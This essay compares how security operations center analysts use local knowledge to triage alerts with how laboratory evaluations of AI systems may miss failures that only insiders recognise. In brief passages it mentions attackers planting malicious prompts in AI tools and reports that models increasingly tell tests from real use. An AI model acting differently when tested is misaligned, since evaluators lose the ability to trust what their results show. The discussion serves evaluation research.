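# How local deployment context shapes which AI safety failures get found

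## Security operations centers, AI evaluations and the question that connects them

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. Most of the work is judging alerts, which monitoring tools send when activity matches a rule or looks unusual. The same alert can mean a break-in at one company and a routine job at another, and analysts often need to know the company to tell which. AI developers have a related problem because they test a system before release, under conditions they set themselves, and then organizations they have never seen put it to work. Telling harm from routine may take local knowledge with AI too, so tests done far from the workplace may miss certain failures.

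In a port scan, one machine tries the network ports of others to see which answer. Intruders do this to find a way deeper into a network. In one case from a security operations center (SOC) in German-speaking Europe, a machine inside the company scanned ports for four hours, and the monitoring tools logged 2,034 events and raised 15 alerts. The machine was the company's own vulnerability scanner, a server running Nessus, which probes on a schedule for the weaknesses an attacker would look for. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave this case and five others from the same SOC to 12 of its analysts, and graded this one as trivial for anyone with the context and as needing further analysis for anyone without it.

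All 12 analysts called the activity harmless. Eight also gave the correct reason, which they got from the scanner's identifier and the asset database, the company's list of its devices and their roles. The alert was a benign trigger: it correctly matched its rule but had a legitimate explanation in that organization. A false positive, as used here, wrongly marks harmless activity as an attack. Moosmann and colleagues classify the scanner alert as a false positive and note that researchers disagree about the boundary between the two categories. The distinction matters because improving the general rule will not get rid of benign triggers. A rule that ignored port scans would also ignore intruders' scans, so someone has to configure the tool to recognize this server.

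In another of the six cases, developers' machines made outbound connections that set off four alerts, although a company firewall rule allowed the developers exactly this traffic. Eleven analysts judged the case correctly, but only one could explain why. Some said it simply felt normal. Across all 72 decisions, the analysts got 60 right and backed only 22 with a correct explanation.

The analysts seem to have known things they couldn't put into words, though the result may have a simpler explanation. The researchers counted four of the six cases as harmless, so an analyst who always answered "harmless" would have scored 67 percent. The analysts also had only about five minutes per case, and the researchers concede that the analysts may have known the reason but explained it badly.

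### From sensor to closed ticket

*A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers* (Sundaramurthy, Case and colleagues, 2014) describes how alerts reach analysts at a multinational company whose SOC monitored around 350,000 devices day and night with 22 analysts. Firewalls, proxy servers and intrusion prevention systems each produce a log. The SOC's central software, a security information and event management (SIEM) system, collects the logs, converts them to a common format and compares them with correlation rules, which describe patterns that suggest a threat. Engineers on a neighboring team write those rules. When events match a rule, an alert appears in a queue called the Main Channel, and a junior analyst picks it up.

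The next step is triage, the first quick judgment of whether an alert needs investigation. Analysts at this company had three minutes for it. Had the Nessus alert arrived there, an analyst who knew the server could have asked the engineers to change the rule or used suppression, a local setting that would have hidden further events from that address for a few hours. An analyst with a suspicion but no proof would have put the address on a watch list. Anyone who needed more time passed the alert to a colleague, the "co-pilot", who did the slower investigations and swapped seats with the first analyst every two hours. Some alerts became cases, with a severity from 4, which junior analysts closed themselves, to 1, for incidents that might involve legal authorities or massively damage the company's reputation.

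The investigation is mostly looking things up. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence at a large university. The analyst checks an outside address against threat-intelligence services, then searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it. The analyst uses address records to match that machine's numeric address to a named device, and a portal to link the device to a person. The analyst then decides, writes a closing report and closes the ticket. Analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting for answers, and a small fraction of it making judgments. For those judgments, they draw on formal procedure and on local knowledge of the university's systems, users and recurring alerts.

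### Tacit knowledge and site-specific knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, began *The Tacit Dimension* from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell." He gave the example that people can recognize a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. The philosophical critique *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that Polanyi's statement does not specify whether people cannot tell at a given moment or cannot ever tell.

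The sociologist Harry Collins worked on that ambiguity for decades. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot or have not set out in formulas, diagrams or instructions. The paper examines measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing once it is set vibrating. A Moscow group had reported extremely long ringing for about 20 years. No Western laboratory matched the result until the summer of 1999, after physicists from Moscow and Glasgow had spent weeks in each other's laboratories.

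In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins sorted tacit knowledge by what prevents people from writing it down. Relational tacit knowledge goes unwritten because people keep it secret or do not realize that a colleague needs to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge involves the human body, as in riding a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and newcomers acquire it by living among the members. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, for instance, but judging how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge. Collins holds that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee."

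Under this scheme, the fact that the developers' traffic was allowed is relational knowledge, because a colleague could have passed it on in one sentence. Knowing how much odd behavior a university should tolerate from its researchers before someone makes a phone call is probably closer to collective knowledge.

One serious objection is that not all of this is knowledge. Collins had also studied physicists who copied a working laser, including a short electrical lead, without knowing that the lead's length mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* counters that they succeeded by copying and not through any sensitivity to the length, so it is hard to call this knowledge. The same doubt applies to the analysts to whom the developers' traffic felt normal. A fair test would be to show them identical traffic from a machine in the accounting department. They would change their verdict if they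 knew something about the developers, but not if they were going by habit. None of the six cases included this comparison.

Site-specific knowledge, unlike tacit knowledge, is defined by its subject, which is one organization's systems, people, habits and history. It can be written down, as the scanner's entry in the asset database is, or it can be tacit. Tacit knowledge need not be site-specific either, as with knowing how to ride a bicycle. Research on SOCs tends to treat the two as one. *How do information security workers use host data?* (2018), which reviews earlier studies of analysts, describes one that found analysts need "tacit, network-specific knowledge" as well as general expertise in attacks and protocols. AI evaluation has to distinguish the two, because a laboratory can ask a company for its asset database but has no comparable way to ask for what the staff cannot put into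 words. Even written knowledge may not reach the person who needs it. The analysts in the European SOC often complained of missing information, but Moosmann and colleagues found nearly all of it in the logs or the asset database.

Interviews are a poor way to collect knowledge that people cannot put into words, and SOC analysts are also reluctant to be interviewed. A team from Honeywell and Kansas State University found that analysts objected to the interruption and were wary of sharing sensitive details with outsiders, according to Jisc's *an anthropologist learns about incident response* (2014). An anthropologist introduced the team to participant observation, in which the researcher does the work under study and keeps field notes. Sundaramurthy and colleagues therefore placed computer science students in three SOCs as working analysts. The students were told to record facts, not opinions,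 in a daily journal of incidents and conversations, which they discussed with the research team every week. In a study by Banstola and colleagues, two doctoral students did the same kind of work for about 14 months. Because the method examines a few sites in depth, without a control group, it is better at showing how analysts reach a judgment than how common that way of judging is.

### What a laboratory evaluation consists of

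A laboratory evaluation tests an AI system under conditions that its developer or an outside tester sets, away from the organization that will use it. It needs tasks, a test setup and a scoring rule, as well as a threshold if the result is to lead to any action. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published guidance for outside testers of language models in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

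Evaluators first define what they want to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, and choose tasks that represent it. They then decide how to word the prompts and query the model. They may adjust the prompts over several runs to find the most the model can do, a process called capability elicitation. Multiple-choice tasks have a simple scoring rule. For open answers, the evaluators write a rubric, which a second language model often applies. In that case, the network advises them to check a sample of the scores against human judgment.

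A threshold is a result at which someone has promised to act. In the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), Bengio, Clare and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Several developers released models with extra safeguards that year because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

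The network's guidance covers automated tests that use existing sets of questions. These are laboratory evaluations, as are staged tests of AI agents and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces its own draft guidance, the US standards agency NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective and recommends them partly for organizations short of time or expertise. A field test, by contrast, takes place where people use the system, or with its real users and tasks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly distinguishes tests of capability from studies of a deployed system's effects, which usually involve human subjects.

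To test whether a model can triage alerts, a laboratory might show it the logs from past alerts with known answers and count its correct verdicts. For the Nessus alert, the right answer is "investigate" given only the logs, but "harmless" given the asset database as well. The test writer therefore has to decide how much information about the company to include, and can include only what somebody has written down. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to approximate real conditions of use as far as is practical. That is feasible for a type of use, such as answering customers, but one company's unwritten exceptions are much harder to reproduce.

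### Three claims about what laboratories miss

An AI failure, for present purposes, is behavior of an AI system, or of people working with it, that causes or risks harm its developers or users did not intend. The suspicion that laboratories overlook failures which local people would catch contains three claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the others:

1. Some AI failures arise only in particular organizations.
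2. Others arise widely, but only insiders recognize them as failures.
3. Laboratory evaluations miss both kinds in a patterned way, not by chance.

The claim about where failures arise has some expert backing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the view that deployments can interact with existing social and economic structures to create risks that tests of individual systems might miss. The caution is warranted because the same document describes audits of organizations and whole systems as uncommon, which leaves little evidence either way. A convincing example would have to be a failure that depended on a combination of systems, permissions or habits peculiar to one workplace, not one that was merely discovered there and would have happened anywhere else.

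Another of the European SOC's alerts illustrates the claim about recognition. It concerned connectivity checks that Windows computers routinely send to Microsoft. Almost any outside reviewer would accept an AI assistant's dismissal of such traffic as normal. But the sender was a load balancer, a device that spreads traffic across servers. Moosmann and colleagues say in a footnote that it should never have sent these checks, so the alert was a true positive. Yet their own table lists the case as a trivial false positive. Even people with access to the site can evidently lose track of what an alert means there.

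Whether more testing would help depends on whether the misses form a pattern. If each laboratory test has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing a failure, the probability that 100 tests all miss it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. But if the failure depends on something that no laboratory test contains, running more of these tests will never expose it.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers' internal red teams miss failures in a pattern. It says they have a "familiarity blind spot" because their members are mostly adult technical professionals, who test for the failures that such people can imagine. The argument is more about users of different ages than users in different organizations, though it would also apply to the latter. The paper's evidence on attacks is less relevant to organizational differences. It cites malicious prompts that attackers inserted into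 AI tools at more than ninety organizations in 2025 as something testers could not have found before release. But an attack that works at that many organizations depends little on local context, and a tester could stage one without knowing any of them.

Automation may add another bias. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating scoring pushes evaluators toward whatever a machine can readily score. They are then unlikely to test for a failure that only an insider would recognize. However, Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a failure that appears only after release may have nothing to do with the workplace where it appeared.

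### An argument by analogy

Comparing security teams with AI evaluators is an argument by analogy, so evidence about port scans doesn't prove anything about AI. In both fields, people apply general rules to behavior whose meaning depends partly on where it happens, so a difficulty that field researchers have documented in security is worth looking for in AI evaluation. The analogy has limits, one of which is that an intruder is a person trying to hide. Each of the three claims needs evidence from AI systems themselves.

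No published work seems to make this comparison directly, but several come close. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies lessons to AI from sociotechnical disasters and from research on high-reliability organizations, which can keep a strong safety record even when their technical parts are unreliable. It gives weight to operational and experiential knowledge, including what maintenance work teaches. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) draws on the same research to argue that organizations should learn from near misses with AI. It argues that tests before release are useful but insufficient alone, and that assessments should also cover the human operators and organizational controls around a model.

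The closest link between security operations centers (SOCs) and AI evaluations is a study done inside a SOC. Banstola and colleagues built an AI triage assistant while working as analysts, and they set out to judge it as part of everyday practice rather than as an isolated technical capability. Over four months, their fellow analysts reused its output in the closing report in more than 90 percent of cases. That figure measures acceptance rather than accuracy, and the people who built the tool also ran the study. It matters more for the comparison with laboratories that analysts rewrote the assistant's standing instructions to fit their own routines and kept several versions to switch between. The system they used was therefore no longer quite the one its makers had delivered.

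## What field researchers saw inside security teams

Michael Wesch, a cultural anthropologist at Kansas State University, trained the students who went to work as security analysts. Over four and a half years, seven students took jobs at five university and corporate security operations centers (SOCs). The research team had already spent years on interviews and short visits. Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues (2017) recall in *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too* that they expected urgent investigations that called for quick teamwork, but within a few weeks the students had mostly found boredom.

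The first student burned out almost immediately. His job was to respond to malware alerts, and for each one he searched logs from several unconnected systems, which produced 70 gigabytes a day, to establish when and where the event had happened. Each search took about ten minutes, and he did at least 15 a day. In an interview he might have said that he correlated logs, which would have been true but would have told the researchers very little. To explain why they preferred fieldwork to interviews, Sundaramurthy and colleagues cite Charles Leinbach and Ron Sears, who went camping with users of recreational vehicles and found that most of them used the shower only as a closet. Computer science students may find an alert queue duller than people who chose the work as a career do, but the team also found that managers across the industry worried about burnout.

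Researchers have trouble getting access to security teams. For *Towards Understanding IT Security Professionals and Their Tools*, Botta, Werlinger and colleagues (2007) recruited in and around Vancouver. They needed management's permission for every participant, but supervisors saw the study as an unpaid burden on overworked staff, and companies disliked telling outsiders even which security tools they used. For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) invited 57 people at 46 companies and interviewed 18. Fieldwork requires even more cooperation. When Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues placed two students in a corporate SOC for six months for *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, an employee had to introduce and vouch for them. Researchers have therefore described SOCs whose managers agreed to be studied, and these may be better run than the rest.

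Interviews do bring out site-specific knowledge that people can put into words. *Preparation, detection, and analysis*, by Werlinger, Muldner and colleagues, examines accounts from 16 practitioners. One of them, a security specialist at an academic institution, told interviewers that users there normally sent fewer than 50 emails a day, so a higher number made him suspicious. His knowledge was local but evidently not tacit. Fieldwork is more useful for things that nobody thinks to mention, such as how the queue limits what an analyst has time to notice.

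### How three SOCs decided what got a second look

The 2014 comparison by Sundaramurthy and colleagues covers three SOCs in the United States. The first corporation in the table is the multinational with the three-minute triage limit.

| | First corporation | Second corporation | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | About 350,000 | Not given | About 50,000 online at a time |
| Analysts | 20 junior, 2 senior | 9 in the US team | 4 |
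| Coverage | Three shifts a day at one site | Sites in the US, Europe and Asia/Pacific; the US and Asia/Pacific shifts hand over to each other | Not given |
| Where an investigation starts | An alert in the main queue | A ticket, usually opened by a detection tool | A ticket, often from the help desk |
| Who looks first | A junior analyst | An outside contractor | The help desk or the analyst with the right specialty |

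If every event took the full three minutes, one analyst at the first corporation would get through 20 an hour, or 480 in 24 hours. That is very few for such a large network, so the correlation rules had to screen out nearly everything before a person saw it. The team tried out these rules in a separate staging queue first. The SOC refused to let software rank the remaining alerts. Its founders had used products that did this and given them up because they wanted a person to judge every event.

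Under the three-minute limit, the co-pilot took over difficult events and could pass them to a senior analyst, while a separate incident management team took the most serious cases. An event that the first analyst confidently misread got no second look. This arrangement is bad for catching an intruder whose activity resembles routine work, because such activity looks easy and so gets the least time. Without a limit, though, the analysts might have spent their shift on the first few difficult events and never reached the rest of the queue.

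At the second corporation, an outside contractor was the first to handle the tickets that the intrusion detection system and antivirus software opened automatically. The contractor passed tickets up to the company's own analysts based on criteria that included a direct threat, blatant misuse, and whether the ticket involved critical infrastructure, the company's most sensitive data or a person whom attackers would especially want to reach. Someone at the company had to decide which people and data belonged in those categories, and this was probably the main way that local knowledge reached the contractor. Some low-severity tickets got no human judgment, because software could close any that a tool had opened and no analyst had taken within seven days. A patient intruder who set off only minor alerts could have benefited from that rule.

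At the university, people with computer problems called the help desk, which passed on what it couldn't solve. Malware went to one analyst and firewall requests to another. Relying on user reports favors incidents that cause users trouble. To find an intrusion that didn't, an analyst had to search the logs. The security operations center kept logs for at least a year from systems covered by the payment card industry's rules, but could delete others after three months. It checked devices for current antivirus software and security updates only on the residence hall networks, because extending the checks to the rest of the campus cost too much.

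The university had 12,500 devices per analyst, not much fewer than the first corporation's roughly 16,000. The university's four analysts also managed firewalls and payment card compliance, while the two corporate teams only analyzed security events.

A warning can also go without a second look when one team passes it to another. In 2013, attackers stole data from the US retailer Target. According to Kokulu and colleagues, a subsidiary's security operations center (SOC) had detected the problem beforehand and reported it to the main SOC, which took no further action for reasons that remain unknown. The team that found the problem lacked the authority to decide how to respond.

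The comparison of the three SOCs can't show which structure catches more attacks, because the sites also differed in size, tools and staffing, and each had a single observer. The students had been there for only a little over two months. Training a new analyst at the first corporation took at least two months, so the student there saw the SOC roughly as a trainee would.

### The malicious download

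One incident at the first corporation began when an intrusion prevention system reported that a machine had downloaded a file designed to exploit a weakness in Java, a common software platform. The traffic came from port 80, the usual port for websites, so the analyst handling the alert concluded that the machine offering the file was a web server and opened the site in a browser. The page offered a well-known program for connecting to Linux computers from Windows, but it looked odd because it contained only one link. The analyst downloaded the file and submitted it to malware scanning services, most of which classified it as malicious.

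By then the analyst was fairly confident that the server was compromised and told the operations manager. The manager asked the analyst to search the logs for every machine in the same subnet, a section of the network. The company had previously found that when one machine in this type of subnet was compromised, all of them were. The analyst found a few other machines sending and receiving suspicious traffic. The SOC opened a case at severity 2, the second-highest level, and the incident management team began looking for the root cause.

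Sundaramurthy and colleagues present this as an example of contextual knowledge and hunches. The context matters mostly in the last step, the decision to search the whole subnet. Any competent analyst could have recognized port 80, distrusted the bare page and scanned the file, and a laboratory could test a person or an AI system on those steps with the alert and a copy of the website. To test the last step, the laboratory would also need the history of that type of subnet at that company.

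The manager's knowledge doesn't seem to have been tacit, since the manager could state the reason and someone could have added it to the team's wiki. A careful outsider might also have searched the neighboring machines, since intruders often spread to them. The incident team was still investigating a "possible compromise" when the researchers wrote up the case, so nobody had confirmed that the other machines were infected. In this case, a memory of past incidents widened a search. Knowing how often that helps would require many such cases, including those where the memory was misleading.

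### Where teams don't look

Past incidents can also narrow a search. Some networks carry too much traffic to monitor in full, so practitioners have to choose which parts to watch. One practitioner whom Werlinger and colleagues studied chose partly by where the most critical incidents had happened before. This is sensible if attackers keep returning to the same places. But a team that watches those places will also find most of its new incidents there, which will seem to confirm the choice even if other parts of the network have had incidents that nobody recorded.

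Teams also can't watch equipment they don't know about. In interviews by Kokulu and colleagues, 71 percent of the analysts and 60 percent of the managers complained of poor visibility into devices and the network's layout, the most common complaint about their SOCs. Administrators of smaller networks connected devices without reporting them. An analyst at a global company complained that staff installed their own routers to get a network working. A manager at an outsourced SOC, which protects other companies for a fee, received alerts from clients' devices that the SOC had never agreed to monitor.

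One university's security operations center expected every student to bring at least four devices to class, so it could not keep a complete list of devices. The participant who worked there said this had not been a problem, because when something went wrong, the team looked for the person who had logged in on the machine. An outside auditor with a standard checklist would probably have marked the missing inventory as a serious weakness. The auditor might still have been right, because the workaround depends on a login, and an intruder's device might never produce one.

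Outsiders often notice what a team has missed. One practitioner studied by Werlinger and colleagues administered a system that was sending malicious traffic. A monitoring organization called MyNetWatchman detected the traffic and told a colleague, who told him. Another practitioner learned of a phishing attack because someone with no connection to the organization or its customers had emailed its privacy office. Werlinger and colleagues describe such notices as a passive method of detection that practitioners relied on because they couldn't actively monitor every system. The people who sent the notices knew less about the organization than its staff did, but they could see its traffic or its emails arriving elsewhere.

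Sites that each study their own part of an attack may fail to recognize it as one attack. In 1989, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) called WANK, for Worms Against Nuclear Killers, spread around the world over DECnet, a type of network. Computer scientists at different sites analyzed it independently, and each made small errors that hid the fact that they were all studying the same worm. Slayton and Clarke (2020) tell the story in *Trusting Infrastructure*, using documents and oral histories with 17 early leaders in incident response. Responders later said that they could have acted faster with a way to share information "among trusted individuals".

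In 1990, eleven response teams set up what became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) to coordinate their work. Formal membership was not enough to make people talk openly about attacks. Ken van Wyk, an early member of the US coordinating center for computer emergencies, organized the first of a series of closed technical meetings. He recalled that participants slowly came to trust one another over dinner afterward. Most participants lived nearby. Local knowledge about an attack reached other organizations partly through friendships, and tended to reach the closest ones first.

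### What managers count

A SOC has to stop attacks and persuade the company to keep paying for it. The second job is awkward because nobody notices a SOC's value until there is a major breach. One of the three SOCs in the 2014 comparison counted the tickets each analyst processed each day and measured the time per ticket. Another relied on success stories, which people without a security background found hard to follow.

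The fieldworkers saw that counting the alerts analysts handle can change what analysts pay attention to. Sundaramurthy and colleagues describe a composite character called Adam, who used to try to investigate alerts but kept finding that he lacked access to the systems he needed. He now closes the easy ones and passes the hard ones up, which adds to his score. When an interesting alert finally appears, his search of a log server times out and a second database returns nothing. He has complained about the tools before, and his manager told him to document the problem. His shift is nearly over, so he goes home.

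Adam's situation is part of a cycle. Managers give broad access only to skilled analysts, since a careless one could do damage. Analysts without it have to follow the standard procedure even when an incident doesn't fit. Analysts who only follow procedures learn little, so managers have no reason to give them more access. They come to feel that the job accomplishes nothing, and eventually burn out and leave. Meanwhile, according to Sundaramurthy and colleagues, the SOC catches the easy threats and ignores the more dangerous ones that take skill and effort to detect.

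When analysts leave, their team loses whatever they knew about the company and never wrote down. Teams can also lose experienced analysts to other jobs in the same company. At the first corporation, a junior analyst who had done well for two years could move to incident management or engineering. The company kept that person's experience, but someone newer took over the alerts. Turnover probably makes triage worse, especially for alerts that only make sense to someone who has seen them before, but the fieldworkers didn't measure this.

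The researchers and analysts built a portal that collected the basic facts about a malware alert, such as which device it concerned and who used it, and filled in the ticket. This cut the work from ten minutes to ten seconds. The SOC's manager then told the compliance analyst to handle malware alerts too, because the tool looked easy to use. That analyst had no background in the work and found the tool too technical, which was hard for him to admit. The researchers redesigned the interface with him, and eventually every analyst in the SOC could use it. The researchers could measure the time saved without knowing the office, but they had to be there to see that the tool had created a new problem for one analyst.

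In *Turning Contradictions into Innovations* (2016), Sundaramurthy, McHugh and colleagues tried to explain why some of their tools had succeeded and others had failed. They used activity theory, a framework from Russian psychology that Yrjö Engeström later extended. It describes work as people pursuing an objective with certain tools, under certain rules, in a community that divides up the labor. Conflicts can arise at any of these points. For example, a company may buy a tool to satisfy an auditor and then expect analysts to find intruders with it. The researchers concluded that a new technology lasts in a SOC only if it resolves such conflicts, including unstated ones. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they analyzed their field notes with a theory that directed them to look for contradictions.

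Standard procedures are one source of tension because they help newcomers but hold back experienced analysts. The fieldworkers clearly sympathize with the experienced analysts, but the history of incident response gives a reason to value procedures. Slayton and Clarke quote a late-1990s guide to setting up a response team, which ranked willingness to follow procedures and deal professionally with outsiders well above technical experience. By then the field was growing beyond a small group who knew each other personally. Responders can rely on an analyst in another country to follow an agreed procedure even if they have never met.

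Managers and analysts in the same SOC can also describe it very differently. Kokulu and colleagues interviewed ten managers and eight analysts about possible problems and compared the percentage of each group that raised each one.

| Problem | Analysts | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Too little automation | 33% | 78% |
| Ineffective performance measures | 50% | 10% |
| Malfunctioning tools | 38% | 67% |
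| Slow response | 20% | 50% |

The samples are tiny. There were at most eight analysts and not everyone answered every question, so 20 percent can only mean one out of five. The explanations are more informative than the percentages. One manager recorded how often the team stopped attacks within a set time, from 30 minutes for the most urgent to 48 hours for the least. The team met these limits 87 percent of the time, and the manager wanted more automation to raise that figure. An analyst elsewhere thought that managers valued automation above the work itself and were getting lower quality without realizing it. The same analyst considered the number of events a useless measure because it includes false positives and makes a SOC appear to be improving.

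Some participants worked in the same organization, so their disagreements are harder to attribute to different workplaces. One analyst found the SOC's automated reports ambiguous and lacking in context, while that analyst's manager thought they were in perfect condition. Someone who asks an organization what its security product or AI system gets wrong could get opposite answers from different people. Managers usually grant access, so outsiders may hear their answer first.

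The interviews may also have missed some of the boredom the students encountered. When Kokulu and colleagues asked about any other problems, one manager named burnout and another named repetitive work and poor motivation. No analyst mentioned any of these. With so few interviewees, this could be chance, but analysts may also be reluctant to tell a stranger they are bored.

Ticket counts also leave out much useful work. In *Caring for IT Security* (2018), Laura Kocksch and colleagues propose thinking of security as a kind of care. This work is continuous and often invisible, and it involves tinkering and experimenting with systems that are never entirely secure. An analyst who asks a colleague about a strange server or corrects an outdated entry in a device list may make later alerts easier to judge without closing a ticket.

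The most serious omission from the counts is the attack that nobody noticed. It produces no ticket, and a fieldworker sitting among the analysts has no more reason to notice it than they do. The first corporation had a red team that looked for weaknesses in the company's own systems and reported those it exploited. It once emailed the SOC about a vulnerable web server, and when analysts searched the traffic, they found that at least one other address had been attacking the same server. Researchers could estimate how much a SOC misses by having a red team stage attacks without warning and counting how many the analysts catch. Neither the fieldwork nor the interviews included such a test, so they show how these teams directed their attention but not how often they misdirected it.

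## How analysts learn what is normal in one organization

After tracing an alert to a machine and its owner, an analyst compares the activity with what is usual for that machine. The analyst then decides whether to dismiss the alert, investigate further or intervene.

*Supporting intrusion detection work practice* (Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi, 2009) illustrates these steps with a typical working day, pieced together from several analysts' accounts. An analyst called Marcus finds 38 alerts from overnight. Some report web server attacks on a machine that has no web server, and another reports a Windows attack on a Linux machine. Marcus knows these machines, so he dismisses these alerts at once. In the afternoon he reaches a more worrying alert about an attempt from overseas to exploit a weakness in a file server. The company has no overseas clients and has never published the server's address,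 so a foreign connection that would be ordinary at many companies is suspicious here. Marcus finds a description of the attack online, along with a patch that prevents it. He messages the server's administrator, who has just installed that patch. Marcus then lowers the severity of the rule that raised the alert so he won't have to investigate the same thing again.

Analysts found it hard to describe how they knew what was normal. One kept the alert log scrolling in a corner of the screen and suspected trouble if it changed more than a few times a minute, though 200 alerts a minute would be typical on some networks. Analysts kept this knowledge almost entirely in their heads. Several thought a database would help. Goodall and colleagues expect memory to fail as a network grows and more people administer it.

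The study combined 11 interviews, meetings with two user groups, a year of mailing list messages and a survey of 54 analysts. Most interviewees administered networks or computers and watched for intrusions among other duties. They often knew every machine because they had set up many of them. Remembering individual machines probably matters less in a large security operations center, where an analyst could never learn them all.

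### Expertise in the trade and expertise in one network

The same researchers, Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi, distinguish two kinds of expertise in *Developing expertise for network intrusion detection* (2009). Domain expertise covers networking and security in general, while situated expertise concerns the analyst's own environment and changes along with it. An analyst who moves to another company still understands how an attack on Windows works, but has to learn which of the new company's machines run Windows. Marcus needed both kinds of expertise to dismiss his alert about the Linux machine.

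Analysts gained domain expertise largely from one another. Every morning they read mailing lists about new weaknesses and attacks, and when a worm was spreading, they raced to publish rules to detect it. But colleagues elsewhere usually had to adjust these rules to suit their own networks.

Goodall and colleagues observe that analysts learn the peculiarities of their own network partly by adjusting the detection system. One team switched on every rule in a new version of Snort, a widely used open-source detection program, and received two and a half million alerts within a couple of hours. Another analyst removed many rules for software that the organization did not run. To do this safely, an analyst has to find out what the organization does run.

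Much of this expertise is also spread across several people. *I know my network* (Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi, 2004), an earlier field study, found far more collaboration than the common picture of the lone analyst suggests. Marcus relied on the server's administrator to tell him about the patch. If he had asked nobody, he would have known that a foreign connection was unusual but not whether it could do any harm.

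### Alerts with a legitimate explanation

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs, most of them in the United Kingdom. The 99% is one lead analyst's estimate of how many alarms were false, not a measurement. When asked what practitioners meant by a false alarm, an incident responder said that many were really benign triggers.

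An alert may have a legitimate technical explanation. One manager's SOC received a flood of alerts because many companies still used outdated versions of Java that really were vulnerable. In another case, analysts investigated a surge in a type of network traffic that they rarely saw. It came from a new security tool that nobody had told them about. Even the networking team, who sat next to them, did not know the traffic's source.

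Sometimes the analyst needs to know about the business. One SOC investigated a large flow of data from a customer to another company before discovering that the customer had recently bought that company. Another analyst learned to check customers' working hours after being misled by a network that went quiet on Fridays. One customer sold a type of folding table, and its orders evidently contained the words "drop table", which are also a database command that attackers use to delete data. Every sale set off a database attack alert. The SOC couldn't turn the alert off because a real attack might use the same words.

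Five of the seven SOCs were outsourced, so they depended on customers for local knowledge. Some government customers classified their network diagrams, so analysts without the right clearance could not see them. One engineer said analysts at these outsourced SOCs reported many alarms to be safe because they were afraid of failing to report something that mattered. At least in that setting, a lack of local knowledge seems to produce too many warnings rather than too few. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through senior managers and relied on self-reports, so the interviews explain how benign triggers arise but not how common they are.

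### Four years of alerts at a supercomputing center

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied security alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. Its nine-member security operations center (SOC) serves more than 17,000 users. The network monitoring tool produced 115.6 million alerts during the periods they examined between April 2018 and July 2022. They also had the SOC's reports on 227 successful attacks over 20 years, 11 of which fell within those four years.

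The researchers classified the causes of only the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onward. By then the center had a router that automatically blocked addresses whose behavior closely matched a known attack.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempts | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

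The first row depends almost entirely on one break-in. In November 2021 an intruder found a database server on which one username had no password. No alert went off when the intruder got in at 3:42 a.m. Two minutes later the server began scanning machines outside the center, and by the time an analyst cut it off at 7:11, the attack had set off 1,101 alerts. The other two successful attacks in this period set off 13 in total. If this intruder had set off no alerts, successful attacks would have accounted for about one alert in a million. When attacks are that rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms.

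The figure for benign triggers includes 2.55 million notices that the monitoring tool had failed to log something. These notices are not warnings of an attack, and a program could pick them out by type. Without them, benign triggers make up about 31 percent of all the alerts. But Yang and colleagues counted an alert as benign only when they had clear evidence, so some of the unknown alerts are probably benign triggers too.

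The researchers needed help from the center's own staff to find that evidence. They went through every category of alert with two SOC analysts, compiled lists of approved scanners, outside security companies, aging machines and joint research projects, and questioned users and administrators. One rule raised an alert when an outside website name pointed to a machine inside the center, because this can mean that an intruder has taken over the machine. But the center also hosts websites for its research partners, and these set off 1.4 million alerts. Because the logs look the same in both cases, the researchers had to list the partner projects by hand before a program could sort the alerts.

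Even the SOC's own staff couldn't explain everything they saw. The researchers found 384 addresses inside the center that had been scanning other machines for no obvious reason. Some belonged to scanners that other departments had set up without properly telling the SOC, and others to scanners that SOC members had set up and not documented. A SOC member had also installed a scanner outside the network to test the blocking router. It was the most persistent source of blocked attacks, active on 573 of the period's 578 days, so an outsider with the complete alert log would have ranked it as the center's most determined attacker.

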